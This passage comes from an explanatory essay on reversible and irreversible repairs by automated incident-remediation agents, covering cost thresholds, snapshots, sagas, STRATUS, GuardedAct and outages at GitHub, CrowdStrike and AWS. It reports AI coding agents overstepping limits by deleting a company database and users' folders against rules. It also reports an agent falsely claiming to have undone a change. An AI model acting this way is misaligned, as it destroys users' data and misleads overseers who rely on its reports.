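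A margin can also cause harmful delay. Setting *M* at 100 makes little difference when *d* = 0, because the agent would roll back first in almost every case anyway. When *d* = 300, it raises the threshold from 0.419 to 0.512. At *p* = 0.5 the agent would then roll back first, at an average cost of 265, when restoring first would cost 222.5. The margin thus changes the choice mainly where a mistaken rollback is expensive. (Some industrial emergencies leave no time for a trial fix at all and demand an immediate shutdown.)

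A strong preference for small fixes can also delay a necessary repair. In Tewari's model, each patch adds a small ongoing burden, and if these burdens grow large enough, the best policy is to patch for a while and then rebuild. An agent that restarts a leaking program every day may face the same choice.

### When the numbers are wrong

The best arguments for a margin rest on the unreliability of the agent's estimates, above all *p*, and not on reversibility being good in itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that a finished software fix was correct, using 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of the fixes were correct. The corresponding figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These models are about a year old,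 and judging a fix is a different task from diagnosing an outage, but both tasks require an agent to judge its own conclusions.

Suppose the payments agent is equally overconfident, and puts *p* at 0.77 in cases where the database is corrupted only 22% of the time. With *d* = 0 the overconfidence does no harm, because 0.77 is still below the threshold of 0.978. With *d* = 300 the agent restores the backup first. It expects this to save money, but restoring first actually costs 224 on average, compared with 119 for rolling back first.

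Preventing this mistake would take a margin of just over 800, about four times the value of the lost records. But with that margin, the agent would also roll back first when *p* really is 0.77, which would raise the average loss by about 184. An agent can also be overconfident about the release instead. If it puts *p* at 0.05 when the true figure is 0.5, it rolls back first, and the average loss is 265 instead of 222.5. A margin against restoring the backup would not correct that error and could make it more common.

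Correcting *p* is a more precise remedy when there are past cases to learn from. Kaddour and colleagues measured the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success. Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the gap from 0.42 to 0.30, and rescaling its original estimates against known results reduced it to 0.01. But rescaling cannot add information. The model's estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating good fixes from bad ones, so the rescaled estimates would mostly be close to the average success rate.

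Other systems have the same difficulty. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing Wi-Fi faults in which 71% of the model's stated confidence values were exactly 0.95, however hard the case. The developers built a replacement score from the validity of the evidence and the agreement between runs and models, but it did not predict correct diagnoses either.

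Variation in an agent's guesses may be more informative. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* reports that models needed 2.46 attempts on average when their first guesses varied little and 4.85 when they varied widely, which is about as many as it takes to guess at random and cross off wrong answers.

### Causes nobody listed, and mistakes that copies share

The true cause may also be missing from the agent's list. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models often invent plausible causes for cloud incidents. In one case, a model blamed failed file uploads on a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, when the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic.

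A failed rollback is weaker evidence of a corrupted database when the errors could have a cause the agent hasn't considered. Suppose the payments errors have a 50% chance of coming from the release, a 30% chance of coming from the database and a 20% chance of coming from something else, such as an expired security certificate. If the rollback fails, an agent that has considered only the first two causes becomes certain that the database is corrupted. The correct probability is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so restoring the backup would have a 40% chance of destroying the day's records without fixing the errors. A conclusive test of the database was worth at most 1.5 in the earlier two-cause example, but here it would be worth up to 88.

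The agent can allow for a cause it hasn't listed without using a margin, by giving "something else" its own probability. That probability is hard to choose because past incidents are a poor guide to causes nobody has seen. This difficulty is the strongest reason to keep some margin, particularly in a new system.

Many copies of one agent can also make the same mistake. If 100 shops use the same agent and all see the same misleading error, a single bad diagnosis could cost them $20 million in lost records. Agreement between agents offers little protection. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three different models to predict whether tasks would succeed, the models agreed on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

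The average cost per shop is the same whether such mistakes happen together or separately, but a firm that insures or runs all 100 shops may survive losses spread over time and not survive them all at once. The firm can account for this by assigning a higher cost to losses that happen together. It can also have one copy restore its backup first while the others wait for the result, if the outage allows time for this. A fixed margin on every irreversible action does neither, because the margin is the same for a single agent as for a fleet.

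Expected cost is therefore the better basis for choosing, and a margin is a stopgap for errors that the organisation cannot yet measure. A penalty on the agent's reward during training can create a similar preference, with the same risk of discouraging a necessary repair. If the agent can only give a range for *p*, it can look for an action that does well across that range. With *d* = 300 and *p* anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent cannot tell which fix should come first, but pausing payments and then rolling back would save at least 85 across the range, not counting the cost of the pause.

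## Carrying out a fix so that it can be withdrawn

Once an agent has chosen a fix, the way it carries the fix out still affects how much a wrong choice costs. A careful agent would take six steps:

1. Read the current state of the system and check that it matches what the fix assumes.
2. Take a snapshot of everything the fix will change.
3. Rehearse the fix without touching the live system.
4. Apply the fix to a small part of the system.
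5. Watch a signal, chosen in advance, that would show whether the fix is working.
6. Commit, which means keeping the change and extending it to the rest of the system, or withdraw it.

Every step takes time while the fault continues, so the agent should skip any step that could not change what it does next. For instance, it gains little by rehearsing the restart of one server out of fifty.

### Reading before writing

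Before rolling back the payments release, the agent should check which release is running and whether an engineer has already started a rollback. If both issue "go back one version", the shop ends up two versions back, possibly without any error message. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls this a silent failure, in which the action appears to succeed and later steps build on the wrong result.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how much an agent's success depends on steps that change something and on steps that only read. The study analysed simulated airline and retail customer service by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Thinking. For each run, it counted how many more or fewer steps of each kind the agent took than in a successful run of the same task. Each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the domain,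 compared with 1% to 19% for each read-only step. State-changing steps made up only 14% to 18% of the total, so an agent can check all of them without interrupting most of its work.

The benchmark's scoring explains part of this gap. It compares the final contents of a database with the correct ones, so a wrong write usually fails the task outright, while an unnecessary search doesn't affect the score. In a real outage, careless reading can lead to a wrong diagnosis and then to a wrong write. The results support putting checks just before writes, but they don't show that reading is unimportant.

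Cuadron and colleagues then made the agent ask the user to confirm each state-changing step, reminded it of the rules at that point, and trimmed old material from its context. Together these measures raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the airline tasks by a relative 28%. However, the simulated user had a description of the right goal. An engineer who has to approve a repair during an outage may know no more about the cause than the agent does.

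### What a snapshot is worth

Suppose any corruption in the payments database would spread (*d* = 300), and the agent puts the chance of corruption at *p* = 0.5. It should then restore last night's backup first. Copying the current database beforehand adds a loss of *s* = 3. If the release is at fault, the database was sound, and the agent can restore the day's records from the copy with a loss of *r* = 20 instead of *L* = 200. If the database is corrupted, assume the copy is worthless.

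The copy therefore saves *L* − *r* with probability 1 − *p*, and is worth taking when

*s* < (1 − *p*)(*L* − *r*).

At *p* = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.5 × 180 = 90, thirty times the cost of the copy. Making the copy lowers the average cost of restoring first from 222.5 to 135.5.

The snapshot can also change which fix should come first. With it, rolling back the release first is cheaper only when

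*p* < (*s* + *b* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *r* + *d*),

which is 43/345, or 0.125. Without the snapshot the threshold was 0.419. At *p* = 0.3, for example, restoring first now costs 100.5 on average, compared with 161 for rolling back first. Making a drastic fix reversible can therefore make it the right one to try first.

A snapshot also protects against causes the agent has not considered. In the earlier example with a third possible cause, a failed rollback left a 40% chance that the database was sound, so a copy would be worth up to 0.4 × 180 = 72. But an agent that had considered only two causes would be certain that the database was corrupt, value the copy at zero and skip it. An organisation should make the snapshot a fixed step before any destructive action, unless copying would take so long that the delay would do more harm than the copy could prevent.

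### Rehearsing the fix in a copy

The easiest way to test a fix before applying it is a dry run, in which software reports what a command would change without changing it. A dry run can catch an invalid command, but it doesn't show how the rest of the system would react. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which tries each repair in a simplified copy of the system to predict that reaction.

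A language model is allowed to propose five kinds of repair: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct applies each proposed repair to a copy made of stand-ins for the real services, which replay the last five minutes of measurements, and simulates the next 60 seconds. It counts a service as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. For every service within three links of the repair's target, it multiplies the fraction of time spent degraded by the service's share of traffic, then adds the results to get the predicted blast radius, *B*.

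GuardedAct then calculates its confidence that it could roll the repair back safely:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *v*).

GuardedAct calculates its confidence in a repair from the repair's blast radius, as a fraction of the largest among the repairs proposed for the incident, and a fixed score for how easily an operator can undo that kind of repair. The score runs from 0.90 for a configuration rollback down to 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out the repair if its confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. For a restart with half the largest blast radius, the confidence is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.55, so the restart needs approval.

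Very damaging repairs can pass under this formula. Confidence never falls below *v*, so a configuration rollback always passes, however much damage the rehearsal predicts. Dividing by *B*max also removes the absolute scale, so a set of harmless repairs can get the same scores as a set of disastrous ones.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a small social-network application with five kinds of fault, running 100 trials of each.

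| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services harmed | Rollbacks that worked | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Five permitted actions, no rehearsal | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm, from 25.6% to 14.2%, came from restricting the model to five kinds of action. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) uses the same idea. Its agents can express only seven kinds of repair, and separate software checks each one before it runs.

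The rest of the improvement came with a lot of work for people, because GuardedAct sent them 35% of its actions. Its average recovery time was 61.4 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to read and approve a repair, and Cai and colleagues do not explain how they modelled people's decisions. In their other tests, lowering the confidence threshold to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, but removing it altogether cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, and these two results are hard to reconcile. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut harm to below 2%, but sent 80% of actions to people and reduced recovery to 65%.

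A rehearsal doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis either. Cai and colleagues note that GuardedAct can still apply a repair to the wrong service if the repair looks harmless in the copy.

### Trying the fix on a small part

The live system may react differently from any copy, so the next step is to apply the change to a small part of it. The online shop could move one payment server in twenty to the earlier release. If payments succeed there but keep failing elsewhere, the release is probably at fault. Comparing the results with those from the unchanged servers helps avoid mistaking a general recovery for the effect of the fix.

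How long the trial must run depends on how often payments fail. If 30% are failing, nine successes in a row would happen by luck only about 4% of the time. If 2% are failing, it takes about 150 successes in a row to be equally sure. The agent should set the required number of successes, and the result that would make it withdraw the fix, before the trial starts, so that it can't keep waiting until the results happen to look good.

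Some fixes can't be tried on part of a system first. All the shop's servers share one database, so restoring the backup affects every customer at once. A small trial also misses problems that appear only under full load, and its effects stay limited only if the system keeps its parts separate. In a small pilot with agents that configure networks, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) found that isolating customers from each other in the network itself limited the damage, whatever kind of tools the agent had.

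When a partial trial is impossible, the agent can still prepare a change without applying it. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a staged commit, in which the agent's changes wait in a holding area until a reviewer or an automatic check approves them.

### Undoing a repair with several steps

A repair may fail after some of its steps have taken effect. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem for databases. A database normally treats a group of changes as a single transaction, which either happens completely or not at all, and often locks the records involved until it finishes. A transaction that lasts hours can therefore delay others that need the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and giving each one a compensating transaction that cancels its effect.

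If a saga has steps T1, T2 and T3, with compensating steps C1 and C2, the system guarantees that either all three steps finish or the finished ones are cancelled in reverse order. If T3 fails, for example, the sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. The system records how to compensate for each step as that step finishes, so that it can resume the cancellation after a crash.

A compensating step reverses the effect of the original step but does not necessarily restore the earlier data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, the system cancels a flight reservation by subtracting one from the current number of reservations, because writing back the old number would erase any bookings made since from the count.

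In the repair plan described earlier, the agent switches off a discount, rolls back the release and cancels stuck orders. If the errors then get worse, it should place the orders again, reinstall the release and switch the discount back on. But customers may already have seen the cancellations and bought elsewhere. Garcia-Molina and Salem's method does not notify people who saw a result before it was cancelled, so an agent's plan needs to include a step to notify them where it matters.

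A compensating step can fail, for instance because of a bug, and repeating it may produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative version of the step ready, or asking a programmer to correct the step before the saga continues. The saga holds no locks while it waits, so other work can go on.

### STRATUS and its rule against making things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies transactions to repairs of cloud services. Its four agents detect faults, diagnose them, carry out repairs and undo failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A lock lets only one agent change the system at a time.

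The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. It records the starting state, runs the commands and then compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of the numbers of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. If severity has risen, the undo agent restores the starting state; otherwise, the changes can be kept.

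To be able to undo a fix, STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, each stored with the earlier state of the resource it changed. The undo agent reverses these actions starting with the latest, as a saga does, and makes no judgments of its own. STRATUS blocks actions that cannot be undone or replaces them with ones that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

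Chen and colleagues prove that severity between transactions never exceeds its initial level, provided that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and no other agent makes changes at the same time. The guarantee doesn't cover temporary harm during a transaction. In one example, a faulty repair raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent returns it to 15. Customers would experience the higher severity, although the other agents never see it.

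The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two benchmarks that create faults in test systems.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, undoing failed repairs before trying again raised the number of problems STRATUS solved from three to nine. Chen and colleagues think this is because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. The retries took time, however. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, while the benchmark's own agent averaged under four minutes and solved 46.2%. The sample is also small, and the result depended on how random the model's output was. With more randomness, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the problems.

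On ITBench, undoing made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected programs cleared the benchmark's artificial fault, whereas a real configuration error would usually survive a restart. The evidence that undoing helps an agent find a repair comes from one small benchmark and an old model. A stronger model would probably need fewer retries, but undoing would still limit the damage when its first repair was wrong.

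### What a severity score misses

A single score can miss problems it doesn't measure. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS detected the problem because it checks alerts, test requests and component health separately before it marks a fault as fixed.

Other failures might pass all three checks. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes services that keep running after an agent has repeated an external action, applied only part of a change or switched to a fallback mode with weaker security rules.

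Adding the counts together also lets an improvement in one hide damage in another. With equal weights, a repair that clears three alerts but disables two machines improves the score. None of the three counts includes lost data. Suppose the payments release is at fault but the agent restores last night's backup. The errors continue and severity stays the same, so a rule that forbids only increases would allow the change even though it erased the day's records. STRATUS's ban on actions without an undo should prevent this.

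A safer rule would add conditions that no improvement elsewhere can offset. The shop could require that the number of payment records never falls and that no security setting becomes weaker.

### Leaving only reversible measures to the agent

An organisation can also limit which changes the agent makes alone. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system with three levels of permission. The agent gathers information freely. It can take reversible measures, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second model has checked the evidence. Irreversible measures need a person's approval. The agent must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes, which the system attaches to the incident record.

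This arrangement suits security work because alarms are often wrong. In tests on recorded attacks, about 9% of the cases the system flagged were false alarms. But those tests measured detection and speed, and none ran the rollback scripts. The description is also inconsistent, since another part requires human approval for every change to infrastructure. The top level includes disconnecting a computer from the network, which an operator can reverse by reconnecting it. The designers seem to have put it there because it is disruptive, so the levels reflect severity as well as reversibility.

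### How an undo fails

Nobody yet knows how often an agent's attempts to undo its actions fail in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found that researchers often design rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. *UndoBench* (2026) has begun to use 36 workflows to test recovery separately from skill at the task. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

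A snapshot may leave out something the fix changed. STRATUS can restore a program's settings, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and effects on outside systems may need other remedies. Even a complete snapshot can be lost with the original if both are on the same disk or the agent's credentials can delete both. The snapshot should therefore be stored where the agent cannot delete it.

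Undoing a fix can have side effects. *Always-On Agents* describes restorations that repeat an action already taken or revive a permission that should have expired. If the shop restores an hour-old list of pending refunds, it may pay some customers twice. One protection is to give each request a permanent identifier so that the receiving system acts on it only once, as tianpan.co recommends for agents' tools.

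Other people may also have changed the system since the snapshot, in which case restoring the old state erases their work, as in the file and database tests described earlier. STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from making conflicting changes, but not an engineer working on the same outage. In the payments example, the agent could avoid the problem by keeping payments paused until it knows whether the restoration worked, although the longer pause would cost the shop sales.

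The signal used to judge a fix may recover for an unrelated reason. Errors can fall because fewer customers are online at night or because a colleague has repaired another component. The agent then commits a useless change and may delete the snapshot needed to reverse it. Comparing the changed part of the system with an unchanged part can help reveal this. If no such comparison is possible, the agent should keep the snapshot at least until the system has run normally through its next busy period.

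## IT operations: change rules and what incidents show

Companies that run large computer systems limited hard-to-reverse changes long before they had AI agents. Many of these limits belong to change management, the rules for who may alter a live system and when. ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, distinguishes three kinds of change:

- A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as renewing a security certificate. Managers approve the procedure once, and staff can then follow it without asking again.
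- A normal change, such as moving a database to a new version, gets its own risk assessment, approval and date.
- An emergency change cannot wait for that process, usually because it is meant to end an outage. A few people approve it quickly, and staff often finish the paperwork afterwards.

Organisations commonly ask for a back-out plan, which lists the steps for restoring the earlier state, the signs that would trigger them and the person who decides. The plan also implies a deadline for deciding whether to continue. If an online shop allows four hours for maintenance and backing out takes 90 minutes, staff must decide within two and a half hours.

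Under these rules, many of the repairs a remediation agent might make during an outage are emergency changes, so they get the least scrutiny when the diagnosis is least certain. An organisation can reduce this problem by approving particular repairs as standard changes before any incident. The shop could pre-approve rolling back the latest payments release but require a person to approve each backup restoration. Managers may also pre-approve an action because staff have done it safely hundreds of times, even when it can't be undone, such as deleting old log files.

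### Mitigations that need little diagnosis

Some repairs are good candidates for advance approval because they help with many different faults. In an article for O'Reilly, Jennifer Mace of Google calls these "generic mitigations" and lists seven that operators can use before they fully understand an outage. She does not discuss how to reverse each one, but doing so is usually simple.

| Mitigation | What operators do | How they can reverse it |
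|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return the service to a version that worked | Install the newer version again |
| Data rollback | Return only the data to an earlier version | Put the newer data back, if someone copied it first |
| Degrade | Make the service do less work | Restore the full service |
| Upsize | Add servers | Remove them |
| Block list | Refuse harmful requests or users | Lift the block |
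| Drain | Send traffic to another site | Send it back |
| Quarantine | Isolate the user, record or traffic that triggers the fault | End the isolation |

Only a data rollback deliberately replaces stored data. The other six are therefore better candidates for an agent with an uncertain diagnosis.

They still require some idea of what is wrong. Mace describes operators who drain a site because a new release is causing errors, then see the same errors 30 minutes later when the release reaches the next site. She also warns that far too many teams wrongly think they have a safe rollback. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new code. Mace recommends regular drills, partly because nobody can predict all the effects of a mitigation on a complex system before using it.

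Google similarly advises its engineers to identify a "Big Red Button" before making a risky change, meaning a simple action that would reverse whatever caused the trouble. One engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

### Trying the cheapest repair first

*Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes Microsoft software that managed clusters of up to tens of thousands of computers and automated simple repairs. Microsoft wanted more consistent repairs, partly because people often caused new failures while trying to fix earlier ones. The software had four responses to a faulty computer: do nothing, reboot it, re-image it (reformat its disks and reinstall the operating system), or mark it for replacement.

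Small monitoring programs called watchdogs tested the computers. When a watchdog reported an error, Autopilot chose a response based on the type of error and the computer's recent repair history. If a computer had a single application error after weeks without trouble, Autopilot might do nothing, in case the fault passed by itself. If errors kept returning, it moved from rebooting to re-imaging and finally to replacement. After a fatal disk error, it went straight to replacement. Autopilot put the computer on probation after each repair and tried another repair if the errors did not clear in time.

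Autopilot did not try to identify which program was at fault. Starting with an easy repair can still make sense, for the same reason that the payments agent should try a rollback before calling an engineer. If the easy repair takes a tenth as much effort as one that is certain to work, it is worth trying first whenever it has more than a 10% chance of working, provided that a failed attempt does no damage.

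In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) developed a repair of this kind, called a microreboot, that restarts one component of a program and leaves the rest running. They deliberately caused faults in an auction website and found that microreboots cured most of the failures that full reboots cured, while being about ten times faster and losing about a tenth as much work. The researchers therefore recommend trying a microreboot at the slightest sign of failure, even when the alarm may be false. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) applies the same idea in stages, restarting the smallest useful set of components before trying anything larger.

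These results depend on how the software is built. No company would share its production application, so the researchers adapted an auction program from Rice University. They kept all important data outside the components that might restart, and components that depended closely on each other had to restart together. Restarting a program that holds unsaved data in memory can lose that data for good, so an agent needs to know how a program stores its data before treating a restart as a harmless first attempt.

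Ranking corrective actions by cost or disruption also doesn't rank them by reversibility. Re-imaging wipes a computer's disks. Autopilot could do this because its services kept copies of vital data elsewhere, though Isard reports that some services still needed a chance to rescue surviving data first. Ganeti's *Instance auto-repair*, a guide to software that manages virtual machines, orders repairs by perceived risk and ranks storage repairs as the least risky. Yet a storage repair can lose data if the main copy is faulty and the repair replaces a recoverable second copy.

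### When new data blocks the way back

A normally reversible mitigation can become irreversible within seconds. On 21 October 2018, maintenance work disconnected the main East Coast data centre of GitHub, which hosts software projects, from the company's network hub for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), failover software, which moves work away from a failed site, treated the data centre as lost and made the West Coast databases the main ones. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast. But the East Coast databases held several seconds of changes that hadn't been copied across, so neither site had a complete record.

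GitHub's engineers saw within ten minutes that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement. While they worked out how to switch back, the West Coast databases accumulated nearly 40 minutes of new data, which simply switching back would have put at risk. The engineers kept that data, rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups and paused some functions to prevent further damage. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub tested its backups at least daily, but it had never needed to rebuild an entire group of databases from them, and loading several terabytes took hours.

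GitHub reported that no user data was ultimately lost, although staff were still reconciling a few seconds of conflicting changes by hand. One of its busiest groups of databases had 954 of these changes. The company considered consistent data worth the longer disruption. It did not estimate the harm from inconsistent data or from the longer disruption, so the case does not show that it made the less harmful choice.

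The failover software acted on a condition that lasted 43 seconds. Waiting a minute would probably have avoided the incident, but it would add a minute of downtime whenever a data centre really failed. GitHub instead stopped the software from moving main databases between regions. A remediation agent should change a failover's reversibility rating as soon as each site holds data that the other lacks.

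### A correction that crashed machines could not receive

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the company's checking software had let the file through. Staff trusted that check, partly because four earlier releases of the same kind had worked. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

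Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that had already crashed had to stay running long enough to download the corrected version, and some crashed again first. In its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024), CrowdStrike told customers to start these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again by 29 July, ten days after the release, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

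CrowdStrike could easily reverse the change on its own servers, but reversing it on many customers' computers required a person's help, so the change is R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. The file was a routine update, not a repair, but an agent that sends a fix to many machines faces the same risk. If a change can break the connection that would deliver its correction, the agent needs another way to reach the machine.

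CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the type of configuration file that caused the crashes. If 1% of the affected machines had received the file first, and engineers had stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike later promised staged releases, tests of its rollback procedure and more control for customers.

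### Automation that removes what still works

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how an automatic system can undo its own safeguards. DynamoDB, a database service on which many other Amazon services depend, has an entry in the internet's address system, DNS. One program drew up plans for which servers the entry should point to, and three independent copies of a second program applied them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

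1. A copy that was running slowly checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then fell behind.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old plans.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up process deleted that old plan, although it was now in use. This removed every address for the service.

The deletion also prevented the software from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours. The slow copy had checked before writing, as a careful agent should, but too early. A check within the write itself would have stopped this sequence, as would a rule against deleting the plan in use.

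The recovery caused further trouble. Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests across servers, began using new servers before those servers' network settings had arrived. Health checks then failed on working equipment, and automatic failover took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched the failover off at 9:36, which brought the capacity back. The removals were easy to reverse, but they still caused connection errors for some customers. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer could remove through failover. Autopilot had a similar limit in 2007 on how many computers could be under repair at once, so that a faulty watchdog could not reboot a whole cluster.

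When credentials expired on some servers in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, its software automatically started replacing the servers, but Amazon could not reliably launch new ones at the time. The unfinished replacements left some customers' databases unusable, and staff did not restore the last of them until the following morning. An agent should confirm that a replacement is available before it takes the old component out of use.

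A less disruptive repair worked elsewhere in the same outage. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers could not clear a growing backlog, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. After several other attempts, they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. New servers were launching again about 75 minutes later.

### Agents that deleted data

AI agents have caused similar damage with much simpler mistakes. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

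When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had deleted the storage volume to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, one of which reportedly forbade destructive actions without permission. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command. It is clearer that the rule failed, because the agent had been told not to delete data but still had the access to do so. The later recovery does not make the decision any safer, because the agent had not arranged a way to restore the data.

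In July 2026 users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the company had investigated "a handful" of reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). On many computers, a setting called $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point this setting at a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the personal folder instead. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access, with neither a sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the computer nor an automatic review of its actions.

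Here the agent misjudged what its command would affect. Deleting a temporary folder is usually harmless, so an agent that rated the action by its purpose would have seen no reason to ask or take a snapshot. Separate software has to check which folder the command will actually delete. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* notes that OpenAI's automatic review is designed to block such actions, and recommends solid backups for anyone who grants an agent broad permissions.

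OpenAI called the behaviour unacceptable even in full-access mode and said it would steer more users towards safer permission settings, add safeguards and publish a fuller account. It had already warned in the model's documentation that GPT-5.6 might try a destructive workaround instead of asking the user, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI also said that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. Organisations should therefore be careful about telling a remediation agent to keep going until a fault is fixed.

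### What 547 failures have in common

There are now enough reports like these to study together. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 public problem reports about coding models and agents. Language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and people confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. The agents performed destructive operations in 134 cases and broke an explicit instruction or constraint in 221. A case can appear in both counts.

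The study's severity scale partly reflects reversibility. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. They rated another 176 high, meaning severe harm that people could repair with extensive work. The two groups together make up 60% of the cases.

Over 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, the tasks closest to a remediation agent's work. These tasks may not be the riskiest, because users may simply assign them more often, and Al Hasan and Biswas state that they cannot calculate a failure rate for any task from their data. They also found that 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were high or critical in severity, compared with less than half for documentation and optimisation. That comparison doesn't depend on how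 often users assign each task, but it could mislead if users report only the worst failures in some kinds of work.

Some incidents involve problems that a reversibility rating would miss. One agent set up an oversized cloud database that its user could have removed at any time, but the user noticed only after six months, when the bill had reached $2,400 and most of the money was gone. Another agent changed a configuration file after its user had told it only to add new code, then reported that it had reversed the change when it had not. After an undo, an organisation should therefore compare the system with its earlier state and not rely on the agent's report.

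Al Hasan and Biswas recommend requiring agents to read the current state before important edits, varying permissions by task, and tying reports of success to evidence such as command records. These measures respond to failures seen in the cases, but the study did not test whether they work. The public reports mostly date from 2025, often omit the model's version, and in many cases concern a single product, Claude Code. The proportions may differ for current agents.

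### The repairs that leave no report

Engineers rarely write postmortems about restarts that worked, so incident reports cannot show how often repairs succeed and are likely to overstate the share of failures that involve irreversible actions.

Suppose an agent makes 9,000 reversible repairs and 1,000 irreversible ones, and 2% of each go wrong. That produces 180 failed reversible repairs and 20 failed irreversible ones. Operators quickly undo most of the first group and report only nine of the 180 (5%), but they report all 20 failed irreversible repairs. Irreversible repairs then account for 20 of the 29 reports, or 69%, although they were only 10% of the repairs and no more likely to fail.

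The harm from too much caution is also easy to miss. The cause is obvious when an agent deletes a database, but if it waits for approval while corruption spreads, the report may describe the long outage and the corrupted database without mentioning the delay. A collection of such reports would make caution look better than it is.

Published research does little to fill this gap. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* could identify the type of evidence in 1,003 studies of reliability and scaling, and only 15.8% of these used data from live systems or described a live deployment. An organisation can get better evidence from its own records if it logs every repair, including the uneventful ones. Microsoft did this with Autopilot, recording the software's actions and the condition of the affected services at the time, to improve the rules for choosing a repair.

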